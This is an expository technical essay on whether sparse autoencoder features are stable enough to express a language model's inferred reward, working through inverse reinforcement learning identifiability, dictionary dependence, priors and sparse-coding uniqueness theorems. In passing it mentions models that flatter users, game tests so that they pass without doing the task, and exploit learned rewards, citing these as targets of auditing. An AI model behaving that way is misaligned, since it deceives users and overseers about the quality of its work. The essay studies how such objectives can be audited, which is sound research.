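# Whether sparse autoencoder features are unique enough to describe a trained network's goal

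## Sparse autoencoder features, fitted rewards and what "canonical" means

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rebuild the internal signals of a larger one from a small number of active features. Researchers use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, because many of the features correspond to things a person can name, such as a famous bridge or a mistake in code. In 2025 and 2026, some researchers wrote a trained system's goal as a weighted sum of such features, such as some credit for careful calculation and some for flattering the user.

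In this work, a "goal" is a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation or response, under which the system's behavior looks like an attempt to score highly. This definition doesn't assume that the system has an aim in any richer sense. The harder issue is the list of sparse autoencoder features used to describe the goal. The list comes from a separate training run whose settings somebody chose, so a goal described with those features mixes facts about the system with artifacts of that run.

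### Activations, and why single neurons are hard to read

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for each piece of the input. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a network that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Each of its layers produces one activation for every patch of the image, every word of the instruction and every part of the coming movement. An activation with *n* numbers is a point in an *n*-dimensional space, called activation space. A direction in that space gives the relative weights for combining the *n* numbers, and a neuron is a single coordinate.

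Researchers can observe all of these numbers, but they are hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that researchers can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input. But in the robot's network, almost every coordinate is non-zero at almost every step, and none of them stands for anything like "the gripper is holding the black bowl". *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, and another in an image network that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

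The usual explanation combines two hypotheses. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space. Under the superposition hypothesis, it fits in more of these directions than the space has dimensions by making them almost perpendicular, which works as long as few concepts are present at any moment. The axis of a single neuron then partly aligns with many concept directions.

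Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent this by training networks in which very few neurons are active, but individual neurons still responded to several kinds of input. They explain why with a toy case in which a single neuron is either on or off, and four equally common kinds of input each call for a different next word. If the neuron fires on one kind only, the network predicts that kind perfectly and guesses among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on two kinds, the network always guesses between two words, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favors the mixed neuron. They gave up on building readable networks and turned to decomposing the activations of trained networks.

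### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation *x* and returns *m* numbers, one for each dictionary feature:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad i = 1, \dots, m$$

Here $e_i$ is a learned list of *n* numbers and $b_i$ a learned offset. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a feature is either silent or active to some positive degree. The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up directions:

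$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a decoder direction, *c* is a constant, and the full set of *m* features is the dictionary. Training adjusts all these numbers to lower a loss, averaged over many activations:

$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes feature activity, with the coefficient λ setting the penalty's strength, so training favors reconstructing each activation from a few features. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because training could otherwise shrink every $f_i$ and lengthen every $d_i$ to match, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used this form on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. Another common design,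 the TopK SAE, has no activity penalty and keeps only the *k* largest feature activations for each input.

Usually *m* is far larger than *n*, so the decoder equation's *n* conditions are generally too few to determine its *m* unknowns. Bricken and colleagues stress that the problem becomes solvable only by requiring sparsity, meaning that nearly all the unknowns are zero. The answer therefore depends on an assumption about how networks store concepts, which is built into the loss function.

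Whoever trains an SAE makes several choices that the network does not determine, including the dictionary size *m*. Bricken and colleagues tried sizes from 512 to 131,072 for a layer of 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token (a word or fragment of a word), and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were never active over a sample of ten million tokens, against 2% in the smallest. Templeton and colleagues had no gold standard for judging a dictionary, so they used the training loss as a proxy.

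Training an SAE also involves choosing the training data and the random seed, which fixes the random numbers from which training starts. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physical equations, observes that infinitely many dictionaries can do equally well on reconstruction and sparsity. It therefore trains three SAEs from different seeds on each network and pairs up their features by the angle between decoder directions.

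Training an SAE doesn't name its features, so researchers collect the inputs on which a feature is most active and describe what they have in common, or have a language model do so. One feature in the 34-million-feature dictionary was active on descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge and also on pictures of it, although the SAE had trained only on text. Examples like this are a large part of why people came to trust dictionary features as units of analysis.

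### Inferring a reward from behavior

Reinforcement learning looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much of a given reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works in the opposite direction. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took highway driving as their example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, the curb, pedestrians and perhaps a mild liking for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive, but did not believe they could write down the exact trade-off. So they assumed that the unknown reward was a weighted sum,

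$$R(s) = w_1 \varphi_1(s) + w_2 \varphi_2(s) + \dots + w_k \varphi_k(s)$$

where *s* is the current state of the road, each φ is a feature that somebody chose in advance ("we have just hit another car", "we are in the middle lane"), and the weights *w* are what the algorithm has to find. The set of φ's is the reward basis.

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights *w*, a policy's average total reward is *w* · μ, where μ lists each feature's total over a drive, with later moments discounted, averaged over many drives. Two policies with the same μ therefore earn the same reward under any choice of weights. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm uses this to imitate an expert. It looks for weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection, and repeats until the margin is tiny. Abbeel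 and Ng proved that this ends after a limited number of rounds with behavior about as good as the expert's, as judged by the expert's own unknown reward. They did not prove that the weights are the expert's, and they note that the algorithm may never recover them, so an imitator can drive like the expert while following a different reward.

In general, a large set of rewards makes the same behavior optimal, a problem Ng and Russell called degeneracy. The extreme case, as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes, is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every behavior equally good and so "explains" all of them. To choose among these rewards, Ng and Russell preferred those that sharply separate the observed behavior from the alternatives. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers a language model's objective by comparing its responses with those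 of a baseline model. It keeps a probability distribution over rewards and uses the distribution's spread to measure the ambiguity.

With language models the evidence commonly takes the form of pairs of responses, one of them preferred. The standard Bradley–Terry model turns a reward into a probability of preference:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

Fitting then means choosing the reward that makes the recorded preferences most probable.

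*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) gives two reasons, both from Ng and Russell, for writing a reward as a weighted sum of features. Linear rewards keep the computation feasible, and although real preferences are surely more complicated, any non-linearity can go into the features. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), on teaching robots from human preferences, lists three usual sources of features: people write them by hand, a system learns them, or a language model proposes them from a description of the task. Whatever the source, the weights cannot express anything the features leave out. Abbeel and Ng showed that if the true reward lies slightly outside their features, the imitator does only slightly worse than the expert, but the missing consideration still doesn't appear in the list of weights. Two adequate sets of features, or bases, can also give different weights. *Efficient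 Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) decomposes rewards over basis vectors and notes that infinitely many bases are valid, each with different recovered parameters.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could help an investigator who audits a trained system learn what it responds to, including things that nobody thought to list. A penalty on long answers, for instance, does nothing about a model that has learned to make software tests pass without doing the task. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, object to earlier models that score qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity separately, because people must rate every response on every quality and each score is still opaque. An SAE needs no such labels and takes its candidate features from the network's own activations, but finding a feature doesn't show that the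 network uses it. Templeton and colleagues, who found features for deception and power-seeking, warned against reading much into their existence, since knowing about lies is different from telling them.

### Rewriting a reward, and fitting one over features

Researchers combine dictionaries with rewards in two ways. The difference matters but is easy to miss because the formulas look so alike.

 The first is rewriting a reward: a reward already exists as a linear function of some activation, and the dictionary only splits it up. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, begin with two versions of a language model, one from before and one from after training on a learned model of human preferences. For each prompt they take one response from the later version and several from the earlier one, and they train a separate network to give the later version's response the highest score. The last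 step of that scoring network is linear in its final activation *h*:

$$R(h) = w \cdot h + b$$

Now train an SAE on *h* and substitute its reconstruction. Whatever the SAE fails to rebuild is the error $\varepsilon = h - \hat{h}$, and the reward becomes

$$R(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \omega_i f_i(h) + \text{constant} + w \cdot \varepsilon, \qquad \omega_i = w \cdot d_i$$

The feature weight $\omega_i$ is positive if the feature raises the reward when active and negative if it lowers it. The weights are calculated from *w* and the decoder directions, without new data. A different dictionary gives different weights but does not change *R*, which was fixed before any SAE was trained. Beigi and colleagues leave the last term, $w \cdot \varepsilon$, out of their scorecard and add a penalty to the SAE's loss to keep $w \cdot \varepsilon$ small. The features in the scorecard are features of the scoring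 network, which is a reconstruction of the language model's objective, so they belong to the language model only indirectly.

The second use is fitting over features. No reward exists beforehand. Zhang and colleagues train an SAE on activations from halfway through a Llama 3 language model, freeze the encoder, discard all the later layers, and learn one weight per feature from pairs of responses with a recorded preference:

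$$R(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \omega_i f_i(x)$$

This formula does not use the decoder. The dictionary is fixed before the $\omega_i$ are fitted to the data, so it limits which rewards are possible. Because each $f_i$ is zero below a threshold, the sum is in general not a linear function of the activation, and a different dictionary gives a different set of possible functions. Changing the dictionary here can therefore change the scores themselves as well as their breakdown. Zhang and colleagues also keep training the layers below the frozen encoder, so the activations that reach it may drift from those on which the SAE was trained.

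Both uses are affected by the degeneracy of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), meaning that several rewards can produce the same policy. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge this but say they need only a reward that explains the change in behavior and supports stable attributions to features.

The first half of that reply seems fair, since such a reward can be useful without being the original one. But a change of dictionary puts the second half, about stability, in doubt.

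### "Canonical", and three levels of agreement

These doubts would go away if every good SAE found the same features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of units canonical if it is unique (there are no variants of it), complete (it leaves out no necessary feature) and atomic (no feature in it breaks down into smaller ones). The paper traces the hope of finding such a set to Bricken and colleagues, who conjectured that a large enough dictionary might find a network's "true features" but said they were agnostic about whether networks are really composed of features or features are a convenient description after the fact. Leask and colleagues conclude that SAEs do not find canonical units, and they remain unsure whether such units exist at all.

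Their illustration of atomicity also applies to rewards. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each color and each shape, so a blue square activates two features. A larger dictionary might have nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates one. The larger dictionary is sparser, so the loss favors it, though it contains nothing new. Suppose a reward gives 1 for blue and 2 for square. Over the small dictionary, it has two non-zero weights. Over the large one, it has five: 3 for blue squares, 1 each for blue circles and blue triangles, and 2 each for red squares and green squares. Every object gets the same reward under both, but a reader of the second list might reasonably conclude that the system has a special liking for blue squares.

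*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a narrower notion, calling an SAE identifiable if independent training runs, given unlimited data, are guaranteed to reach approximately the same dictionary, apart from the order and sign of the features. This covers only uniqueness, so an identifiable dictionary could still miss features or merge several into one. Some merging would remain even with unlimited data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that if two features always occur together, no method that only tries to reconstruct the activations can reliably tell them apart.

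A fitted goal can still be useful if it isn't canonical, because two fitted goals can agree in different ways. They may assign the same rewards to the same inputs, depend on the same subspace of activation space (a set of directions and all their mixtures), or put the same weights on the same named features.

Two agents that price flats can agree on values and on subspace but disagree on named features. Suppose one charges 50,000 for each bedroom and 30,000 for each other room, while a second charges 30,000 for every room, plus 20,000 for each bedroom. They quote the same price for every possible flat, and both prices depend on the same two counts, so they agree on values and on subspace. But their named features differ, and even "bedroom", which both use, is worth 50,000 to the first and 20,000 to the second. A third agent that used the same two counts at different rates would share the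 subspace but not the values. A fourth might charge by floor area alone. In a town where every bedroom measures 15 square meters and every other room 9, a suitable rate per square meter reproduces the first agent's prices exactly, but the prices can differ for flats with rooms of other sizes. A claim that two agents agree on values should therefore always specify the inputs on which they agree.

The middle level matters in practice. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAEs trained from different seeds can differ in their individual features and still recover the same low-dimensional subspaces. So a fitted goal might stay the same at one level and change at another. The question is at which level, if any, it stays the same when the dictionary's seed, size or training data changes.

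## Mathematics of the reward: which parts depend on the dictionary

Part of the answer is plain algebra, and it comes out differently for rewriting a reward and for fitting one over features.

### Rewriting: one total, many breakdowns

Rewriting a reward $R(h) = w \cdot h + b$ in terms of SAE features gives each feature the weight $w \cdot d_i$, and the SAE's reconstruction error contributes $w \cdot \varepsilon$. The feature weights, activations, constant and error term all change when the SAE changes, but the changes always cancel, so $R(h)$ stays the same.

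If an activation is *h* = (1, 2) and the reward has *w* = (1, 0.5) and no constants, the reward is 2. Dictionary A has the two axes as its decoder directions, and dictionary B has the same axes rotated by 45 degrees. Both reconstruct *h* exactly.

| Feature | Decoder direction | Feature weight | Activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A2 | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
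| B1 | (1, 1)/√2 | 1.06 | 2.12 | 2.25 |
| B2 | (−1, 1)/√2 | −0.35 | 0.71 | −0.25 |

Both pairs of contributions add up to 2, but a reader of A would report that two features raise the reward, while a reader of B would report that one raises it and another lowers it. Both are correct, because a feature weight measures how the reward changes when that feature rises and *the other features of the same dictionary stay fixed*. Raising B2 alone means lowering the first coordinate of *h* and raising the second by the same amount, which lowers the reward because the first coordinate counts double. Coefficients in a statistical regression can change sign for the same reason when the other variables are replaced.

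If only one feature can be active per input, as in a very sparse TopK SAE, A keeps A2, its largest activation, which contributes 1.0 to the reward and leaves the other 1.0 in the error term. B keeps B1, which contributes 2.25, so its error term is −0.25. A scorecard that omits the error term would understate the reward by half under A and overstate it by an eighth under B. The penalty that Beigi and colleagues place on $w \cdot \varepsilon$ reduces this error, but it doesn't distinguish between A and B once two features may be active, because both then have no error.

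Real dictionaries have more directions than the activation has dimensions, so even a single dictionary can build the same activation in more than one way. If dictionary A gains the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 as a third feature, *h* can be built from two features either as 1 unit of the first axis and 2 of the second, or as 1.41 units of the diagonal and 1 of the second axis. The two features get credits of 1 and 1 in the first case, and 1.5 and 0.5 in the second. The encoder determines which combination is used, and an activity penalty favors the second because its activations sum to 2.41 instead of 3.

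The weight $w \cdot d_i$ depends on the feature's own direction and on nothing else in the dictionary, so two SAEs that find the same direction give it the same weight, however much they differ elsewhere. But if two directions of length one have a cosine similarity of only 0.9, their weights can differ by up to 0.45 times the length of $w$. In the worst case, one weight is +0.22 times that length and the other is −0.22 times that length. How often real dictionaries come near the worst case is an empirical question.

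The reward's independence from the dictionary also holds only for the full sum over features. Beigi and colleagues identify the features they hold responsible for exploiting the reward, and one of their repairs retrains the model on the remaining features alone. In the example, dropping A2 leaves a reward equal to the first coordinate of *h*, while dropping B2 leaves 0.75 times the sum of both coordinates. These rewards would train different systems, so editing a reward feature by feature makes it depend on the dictionary again.

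### What behavior leaves open before any dictionary

In the example, *R* was given. In practice, someone has to infer it, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can't determine it uniquely even when no dictionary is involved. One reason is that rescaling a reward doesn't change behavior, as *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out.

Reward shaping is a less obvious one. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, let Φ be any function of the state, which they call a potential, and add the change in potential to the reward for each step from a state *s* to the next state *s′*:

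$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here *a* is the action and γ is the discount factor, by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. The optimal policy stays the same. Suppose a robot earns 10 for reaching a desk through a corridor, with no discounting. If the corridor has a potential of 4 and everything else has a potential of 0, the robot now earns 4 for entering the corridor and 6 for reaching the desk, and it loses the 4 if it turns back. It behaves as before, but someone reading the second reward would conclude that the robot values being in the corridor.

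Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse: any change to the reward other than shaping and positive rescaling can spoil the optimal policy in some environment. For one particular environment the ambiguity is wider. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked it out for agents that randomize, meaning agents that earn a small bonus, weighted by λ, for keeping their choices varied. Pick any number *v*(*s*) for the long-run value of each state. Exactly one reward then produces both the observed policy π and those values:

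$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, v(s')$$

where *T* gives the probabilities of the next state. With 10 states and 4 actions the reward has 40 entries, a policy supplies 30 independent numbers, and 10 stay free. Cao and colleagues add that describing states by features helps in fitting a model but does little to change this problem.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers an observer who knows the exact average return of every possible policy. Even this much richer data would not fully determine the reward. If the reward may depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action, it has 400 entries in the same small world, and at least 369 of them remain free. Most of this is the harmless freedom to move reward among the possible next states without changing the average.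 If the reward depends only on the current state and action, 9 of its 40 entries remain free.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues what each kind of data leaves undetermined about the reward, assuming an unlimited supply of that data. Noisy comparisons of the Bradley–Terry kind, in which a judge errs more often when two options are close, reveal more about the reward than comparisons by a judge who never errs. The frequency of the errors shows how large the gap between the options is, while error-free comparisons show only their order. Noisy comparisons of arbitrary fragments of behavior determine the reward exactly for everything that can happen, but noisy comparisons of whole episodes from the start leave some reward shaping undetermined.

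Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is used for. A data source is good enough for a purpose if any two rewards that produce the same data also give the same result for that purpose. By this test, most sources suffice for computing an optimal policy in the environment where the data came from. Moving to another environment is much harder. If the reward can depend on the next state, a reward that fits the first environment perfectly can have any average value for an action whose outcomes are different in the second.

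The test is useful for fitted goals too, because it separates purposes that need only the reward, such as ranking responses, from those that need more. A list of feature weights also depends on a dictionary, so results about rewards alone can't validate the list.

### Contrastive IRL fixes values and leaves weights open

Beigi and colleagues prove an identifiability result for their own method, which they call contrastive IRL. They model the language model after training as a reweighted version of the model before it. For a prompt *x* and a response τ,

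$$\pi_E(\tau \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_0(\tau \mid x)\, e^{R(x,\tau)/\beta}$$

where π₀ is the earlier model, π_E the later one, β says how strongly training held the model near its starting point, and *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to one. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a given response among the scoring network's candidates is the later model's is its exponentiated reward divided by the sum for all candidates. The earlier model's probabilities and *Z*(*x*) cancel, which is what makes the method affordable, since nobody could sum over all possible responses to compute *Z*(*x*).

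Adding the same number to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of these probabilities. Conversely, if two rewards give the same probabilities for every possible set of candidates, they agree on the difference in score between any two responses to the same prompt. The reward is therefore identifiable only up to a constant that can vary by prompt.

This is a one-step version of what Cao and colleagues found. The prompt is the state, the whole response is a single action, and no state follows, so their free values reduce to one number per prompt. Spreading the reward over the response's tokens would bring back reward shaping. Any potential over partial responses moves credit between tokens and leaves the totals for whole responses unchanged, up to the usual constant. So this kind of behavior can't establish which words the reward came from.

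The proof drops β, although the model of training includes it. The scoring network learns *R*/β, and an outside auditor generally doesn't know β, so the original reward is also uncertain by a positive factor. This is a small loss because the factor is the same for all feature weights and preserves their signs and order.

Beigi and colleagues say their corollary guarantees both relative reward differences and gradient-based attributions, which assign credit by how the reward changes as the response changes. They are right about the reward differences, but the claim about attributions doesn't extend to dictionary features, for two reasons.

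One limitation is that the corollary concerns the reward as a function of text, while the features belong to the internal activations of one scoring network. Another network can compute the same function with different activations. In the earlier example, suppose the first coordinate of *h* is doubled, the second is halved, and *w* is adjusted to compensate, so that *h* = (2, 1) and *w* = (0.5, 1). The reward is still 2, but the features along the axes now have weights 0.5 and 1 instead of 1 and 0.5, which reverses their ranking by weight. Their contributions are still 1 and 1, so contributions are safer to report than weights. In a real case, even the contributions would probably change. An SAE trained on the rescaled activations counts errors in the first coordinate four times as heavily as before and errors in the second a quarter as heavily, so it may well learn other directions.

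The other reason concerns features that depend only on the prompt. Suppose a feature is equally active for every response to a medical question. Whatever its weight, it contributes the same amount to every candidate's score, and that amount is absorbed into the prompt-dependent constant. Contrastive data therefore cannot show whether the system is drawn to medical topics. The formula $w \cdot d_i$ still produces a weight for this feature, but it reflects accidents of the scoring network's training. The same holds for pairs of responses to a single prompt under the Bradley–Terry model, and for any combination of features whose total depends only on the prompt.

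### Fitting over features: when the weights have one answer

When no reward exists beforehand, the feature weights are the unknowns, and Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give a theorem about whether they have a unique solution in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They study two experts who pursue the same reward in different environments or with different discount factors. Cao and colleagues had found a condition under which such a pair determines the reward up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues made that condition easy to check, then extended it to rewards of the form *w* · *f*(*s*, *a*), where the *d* features in *f* are given.

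Whether the data determine the reward depends on the rank of a matrix, which is the number of its linearly independent columns. The matrix has one column for each state in each of the two environments and one for each feature, for a total of 2|*S*| + *d*, where |*S*| is the number of states and *d* the number of features. If some combination of the features is constant everywhere, the data determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank is one less than the number of columns. If no combination is constant, the data determine the reward completely when the rank equals the number of columns. Both conditions are easier to meet with fewer features.

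A companion result shows how identifying the reward can fail. Rolland and colleagues call a state variable exogenous if it evolves independently of the agent's actions, as the weather does. A reward on such a variable doesn't affect behavior, so no number of experts is enough to identify the full reward. The user's first prompt in a conversation with a language model is much like an exogenous variable, which leads to the medical-question problem described earlier.

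The theorem for features assumes that they are linearly independent, meaning that no weighted combination of them is zero on every input unless all the weights are zero. A dictionary with more features than dimensions can satisfy this, because thresholds make the activations non-linear functions of *h*. But SAE dictionaries can still violate the assumption. A feature that never activates can have any weight without changing the reward, and if two features always activate together in a fixed proportion, any change to one's weight can be offset by changing the other's. Preference data also supply at most one equation per pair of responses, so 50,000 pairs and a dictionary of 65,536 features would leave at least 15,536 independent ways to alter the weights without affecting the fit.

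Even if the condition holds, the answer is unique only for that set of features. Another dictionary can satisfy the same condition and give its own unique answer. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates this on a small scale, with an agent on a five-by-five grid whose rewards for being at home and at water drift over time. The algorithm receives no features. It looks for rewards that explain the behavior and together span as few dimensions as possible, and then reads features off that span. To compare its weights with the true ones, the paper first aligns its features with the true features and then removes differences of shift and scale. After these steps, the features match closely. The span came from behavior, but choosing the axes within it required the true features, which nobody has for a language model.

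Changing the dictionary can also change the scores themselves. Suppose each feature in the earlier dictionaries A and B measures *h* along its own direction and returns zero when the result is negative. Suppose also that in all the data the second coordinate is at least as large as the first and neither is negative. All four features are linear in that region, and both dictionaries can express the reward *w* = (1, 0.5) perfectly. With enough data, A learns the weights 1 and 0.5, B learns 1.06 and −0.35, and their scores agree on every input in the region. Outside it, at *h* = (2, 1), A's fit gives 2.5, but B's gives 2.25 because its second feature returns zero. At (4, 0) the scores are 4 and 3. Two fits that agree on all their training data can therefore give different scores on new inputs, and the difference comes entirely from the dictionaries.

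### The prior belongs to the dictionary

When there is too little data to determine the weights, in practice a prior or an equivalent penalty selects among the weights that fit. A prior is an assumption, made before seeing the data, about which weights are plausible. One common choice is an equal-variance Gaussian prior, which treats all features alike and favors weights with a small sum of squares. Another is a sparse, or L1, prior, which favors weights with a small sum of absolute values and tends to leave most of them at exactly zero.

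Suppose the data contain one comparison, between responses with activations (1, 5) and (3, 6), and that the second scores 2.5 higher. The difference in activation is (2, 1), so every *w* with 2*w*₁ + *w*₂ = 2.5 fits. Each prior makes its choice over each dictionary:

| Prior | Weights over A | Weights over B | Gain from raising the second coordinate by 1 (A) | Same gain (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
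| Equal-variance Gaussian | 1 and 0.5 | 1.06 and −0.35 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sparse (L1) | 1.25 and 0 | 1.18 and 0 | 0 | 0.83 |

The Gaussian prior recovers the same reward under both dictionaries, because the sum of squared weights is the squared length of *w*, and rotating the axes doesn't change a length. The sum of absolute values does change under rotation. Both sparse fits describe a reward that depends on a single feature, but that feature is the first coordinate under A and the sum of the two coordinates under B. The two fits predict different rewards for new responses, so the dictionaries disagree about more than names.

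The Gaussian prior protects the result only against rotations of the dictionary. Suppose the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 is again added to dictionary A, but all three features now measure *h* along their own directions. The sparse fit uses the diagonal instead of the first axis, because a weight of 1.18 is penalized less than one of 1.25. The Gaussian fit spreads its weight over all three features, and the gain from raising the second coordinate increases from 0.5 to 0.66. A prior that treats all features alike favors the directions that the dictionary covers more densely. A larger dictionary that lists a concept several times therefore makes rewards based on that concept more plausible before any data arrive.

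An L1 penalty can have an advantage over a Gaussian prior when most features are irrelevant. Ng's *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* proves that, for classifiers trained with an L1 penalty, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features. The method can therefore work even when irrelevant features vastly outnumber examples, as they may when a reward is fitted to tens of thousands of dictionary features from a modest set of preferences. But this advantage depends on the reward being sparse in the chosen dictionary, and if it isn't, the L1 fit will still be short and readable. A Bayesian method that reports the uncertainty of each weight has the same problem, because it computes that uncertainty with the dictionary held fixed. Two dictionaries may give quite different weights, each with small uncertainty.

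### What each level of agreement asks of the basis

Agreement on reward values requires the least of the dictionary. Rewriting the reward as a sum over features requires nothing of it, provided the sum includes the error term. If a scorecard omits that term, the dictionary has to be complete, but only along *w*. Fitting a reward over features requires a dictionary that can express the reward on the inputs in question, and enough data to outweigh the prior. None of this requires the features to be unique or atomic.

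Rewriting the reward is again trivial at the level of the subspace, because a linear reward depends on a single direction, *w*, which existed before the SAE. Fitting a reward over features requires the dictionaries to cover the same reward-relevant directions, though they may divide them differently. The flat-pricing agents that counted bedrooms and rooms in two ways used different bases with the same span. Even a shared span doesn't guarantee the same result when there is little data. A and B span the same plane, but the two sparse fits gave different lines within it.

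Two analyses can agree on how to describe a reward in named features only if the features are unique, at least those with substantial weight, and are scaled by the same convention. The dictionary also needs to be complete, because if a relevant feature is missing, fitting the reward assigns its contribution to features that tend to occur with it, and rewriting the reward in terms of the dictionary puts that contribution in the error term. The data must also determine the weights, which rules out claims about features that depend only on the prompt.

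Two people who use the same dictionary of colored shapes will agree that blue squares have weight 3, whether or not the dictionary's features are atomic. They need atomic features only to claim that the system values blue squares as such, because it may value blue and square separately.

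## Theorems and synthetic tests: when the true features can be recovered

Well-trained SAEs would all give the same features if they recovered the ones the network uses, assuming such features exist. Mathematicians have proved that recovery is possible under certain conditions, and researchers have tested SAEs on artificial data whose features they chose.

### Sparse codes and the spark

The oldest results come from sparse coding, a branch of signal processing. They assume that every activation is exactly a weighted sum of a few directions from a fixed list. One activation may have several such sums even when the list is known, and when it isn't, several lists may account for all the activations.

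Donoho and Elad (2003) studied the case where the list of directions is known. They defined the list's spark as the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that one is a combination of the others. An activation can be written in at most one way as a combination of fewer than half as many directions as the spark. If two different combinations of at most *k* directions gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 2*k* directions that adds up to zero, so *k* would be at least half the spark.

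Suppose a dictionary has four directions in three dimensions, *a* = (1, 0, 0), *b* = (0, 1, 0), *c* = (0, 0, 1) and *d* = (1, 1, −1). Any three are linearly independent but all four are not, so the spark is 4 and the guarantee covers only activations with one active direction. It fails for activations with two active directions because *a* + *b* and *c* + *d* both equal (1, 1, 0). As in the earlier example with the diagonal, a reward's breakdown then depends on which pair the encoder picks.

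In *n* dimensions the spark is at most *n* + 1. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google that many SAE studies use, has activations of 2,304 numbers, so the guarantee covers at most 1,152 active features. If three features share a plane, however, the spark drops to 3 and the guarantee covers only activations with one active feature. Computing the spark of a large dictionary is infeasible because it requires checking an enormous number of subsets. A cruder guarantee uses the coherence μ, the largest cosine similarity (ignoring sign) between any two directions, and covers activations with fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 active features. At a coherence of 0.15, that means at most three active features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* notes that researchers know little about whether SAEs learn dictionaries that meet any such condition.

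When the list is unknown, it must be inferred from the activations. Activations built from the same *k* directions lie on a common *k*-dimensional flat surface, and the individual directions can be found where these surfaces intersect. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) used this idea to prove that the list is unique, apart from the order and scale of its members, if every activation uses exactly *k* directions, *k* is less than half the spark, and the data include at least *k* + 1 activations for every possible combination of *k* directions, none of them specially aligned. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved related results on how many sparse samples are enough, and *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) treats noisy signals.

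Without sparsity, the activations no longer lie on the surfaces that identify the features. Suppose a network has two features whose directions are the axes of a plane. If only one is active at a time, the activations fall on two rays, which give the directions. If both are always active, the activations fill the quarter-plane between the axes, and the directions (1, −0.2) and (−0.2, 1) reconstruct every point as well as the true ones, also with two positive feature activations.

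Language models don't meet the conditions of these theorems. With 50 features and three active at a time, Aharon and colleagues' condition requires 78,400 activations. With 16,384 features and 34 active, it requires more than 10¹⁰⁰, and many combinations of concepts never occur in text. These conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, so the features may still be recoverable. The theorems also assume exact reconstruction, whereas Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance unexplained.

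### Recovery theorems for SAEs

The classical results apply to an ideal search over all sparse combinations. An SAE's encoder uses only one matrix multiplication and a threshold, and *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* suggests that this encoder is too simple to find the solutions the theory covers. Theorems about SAEs themselves are recent.

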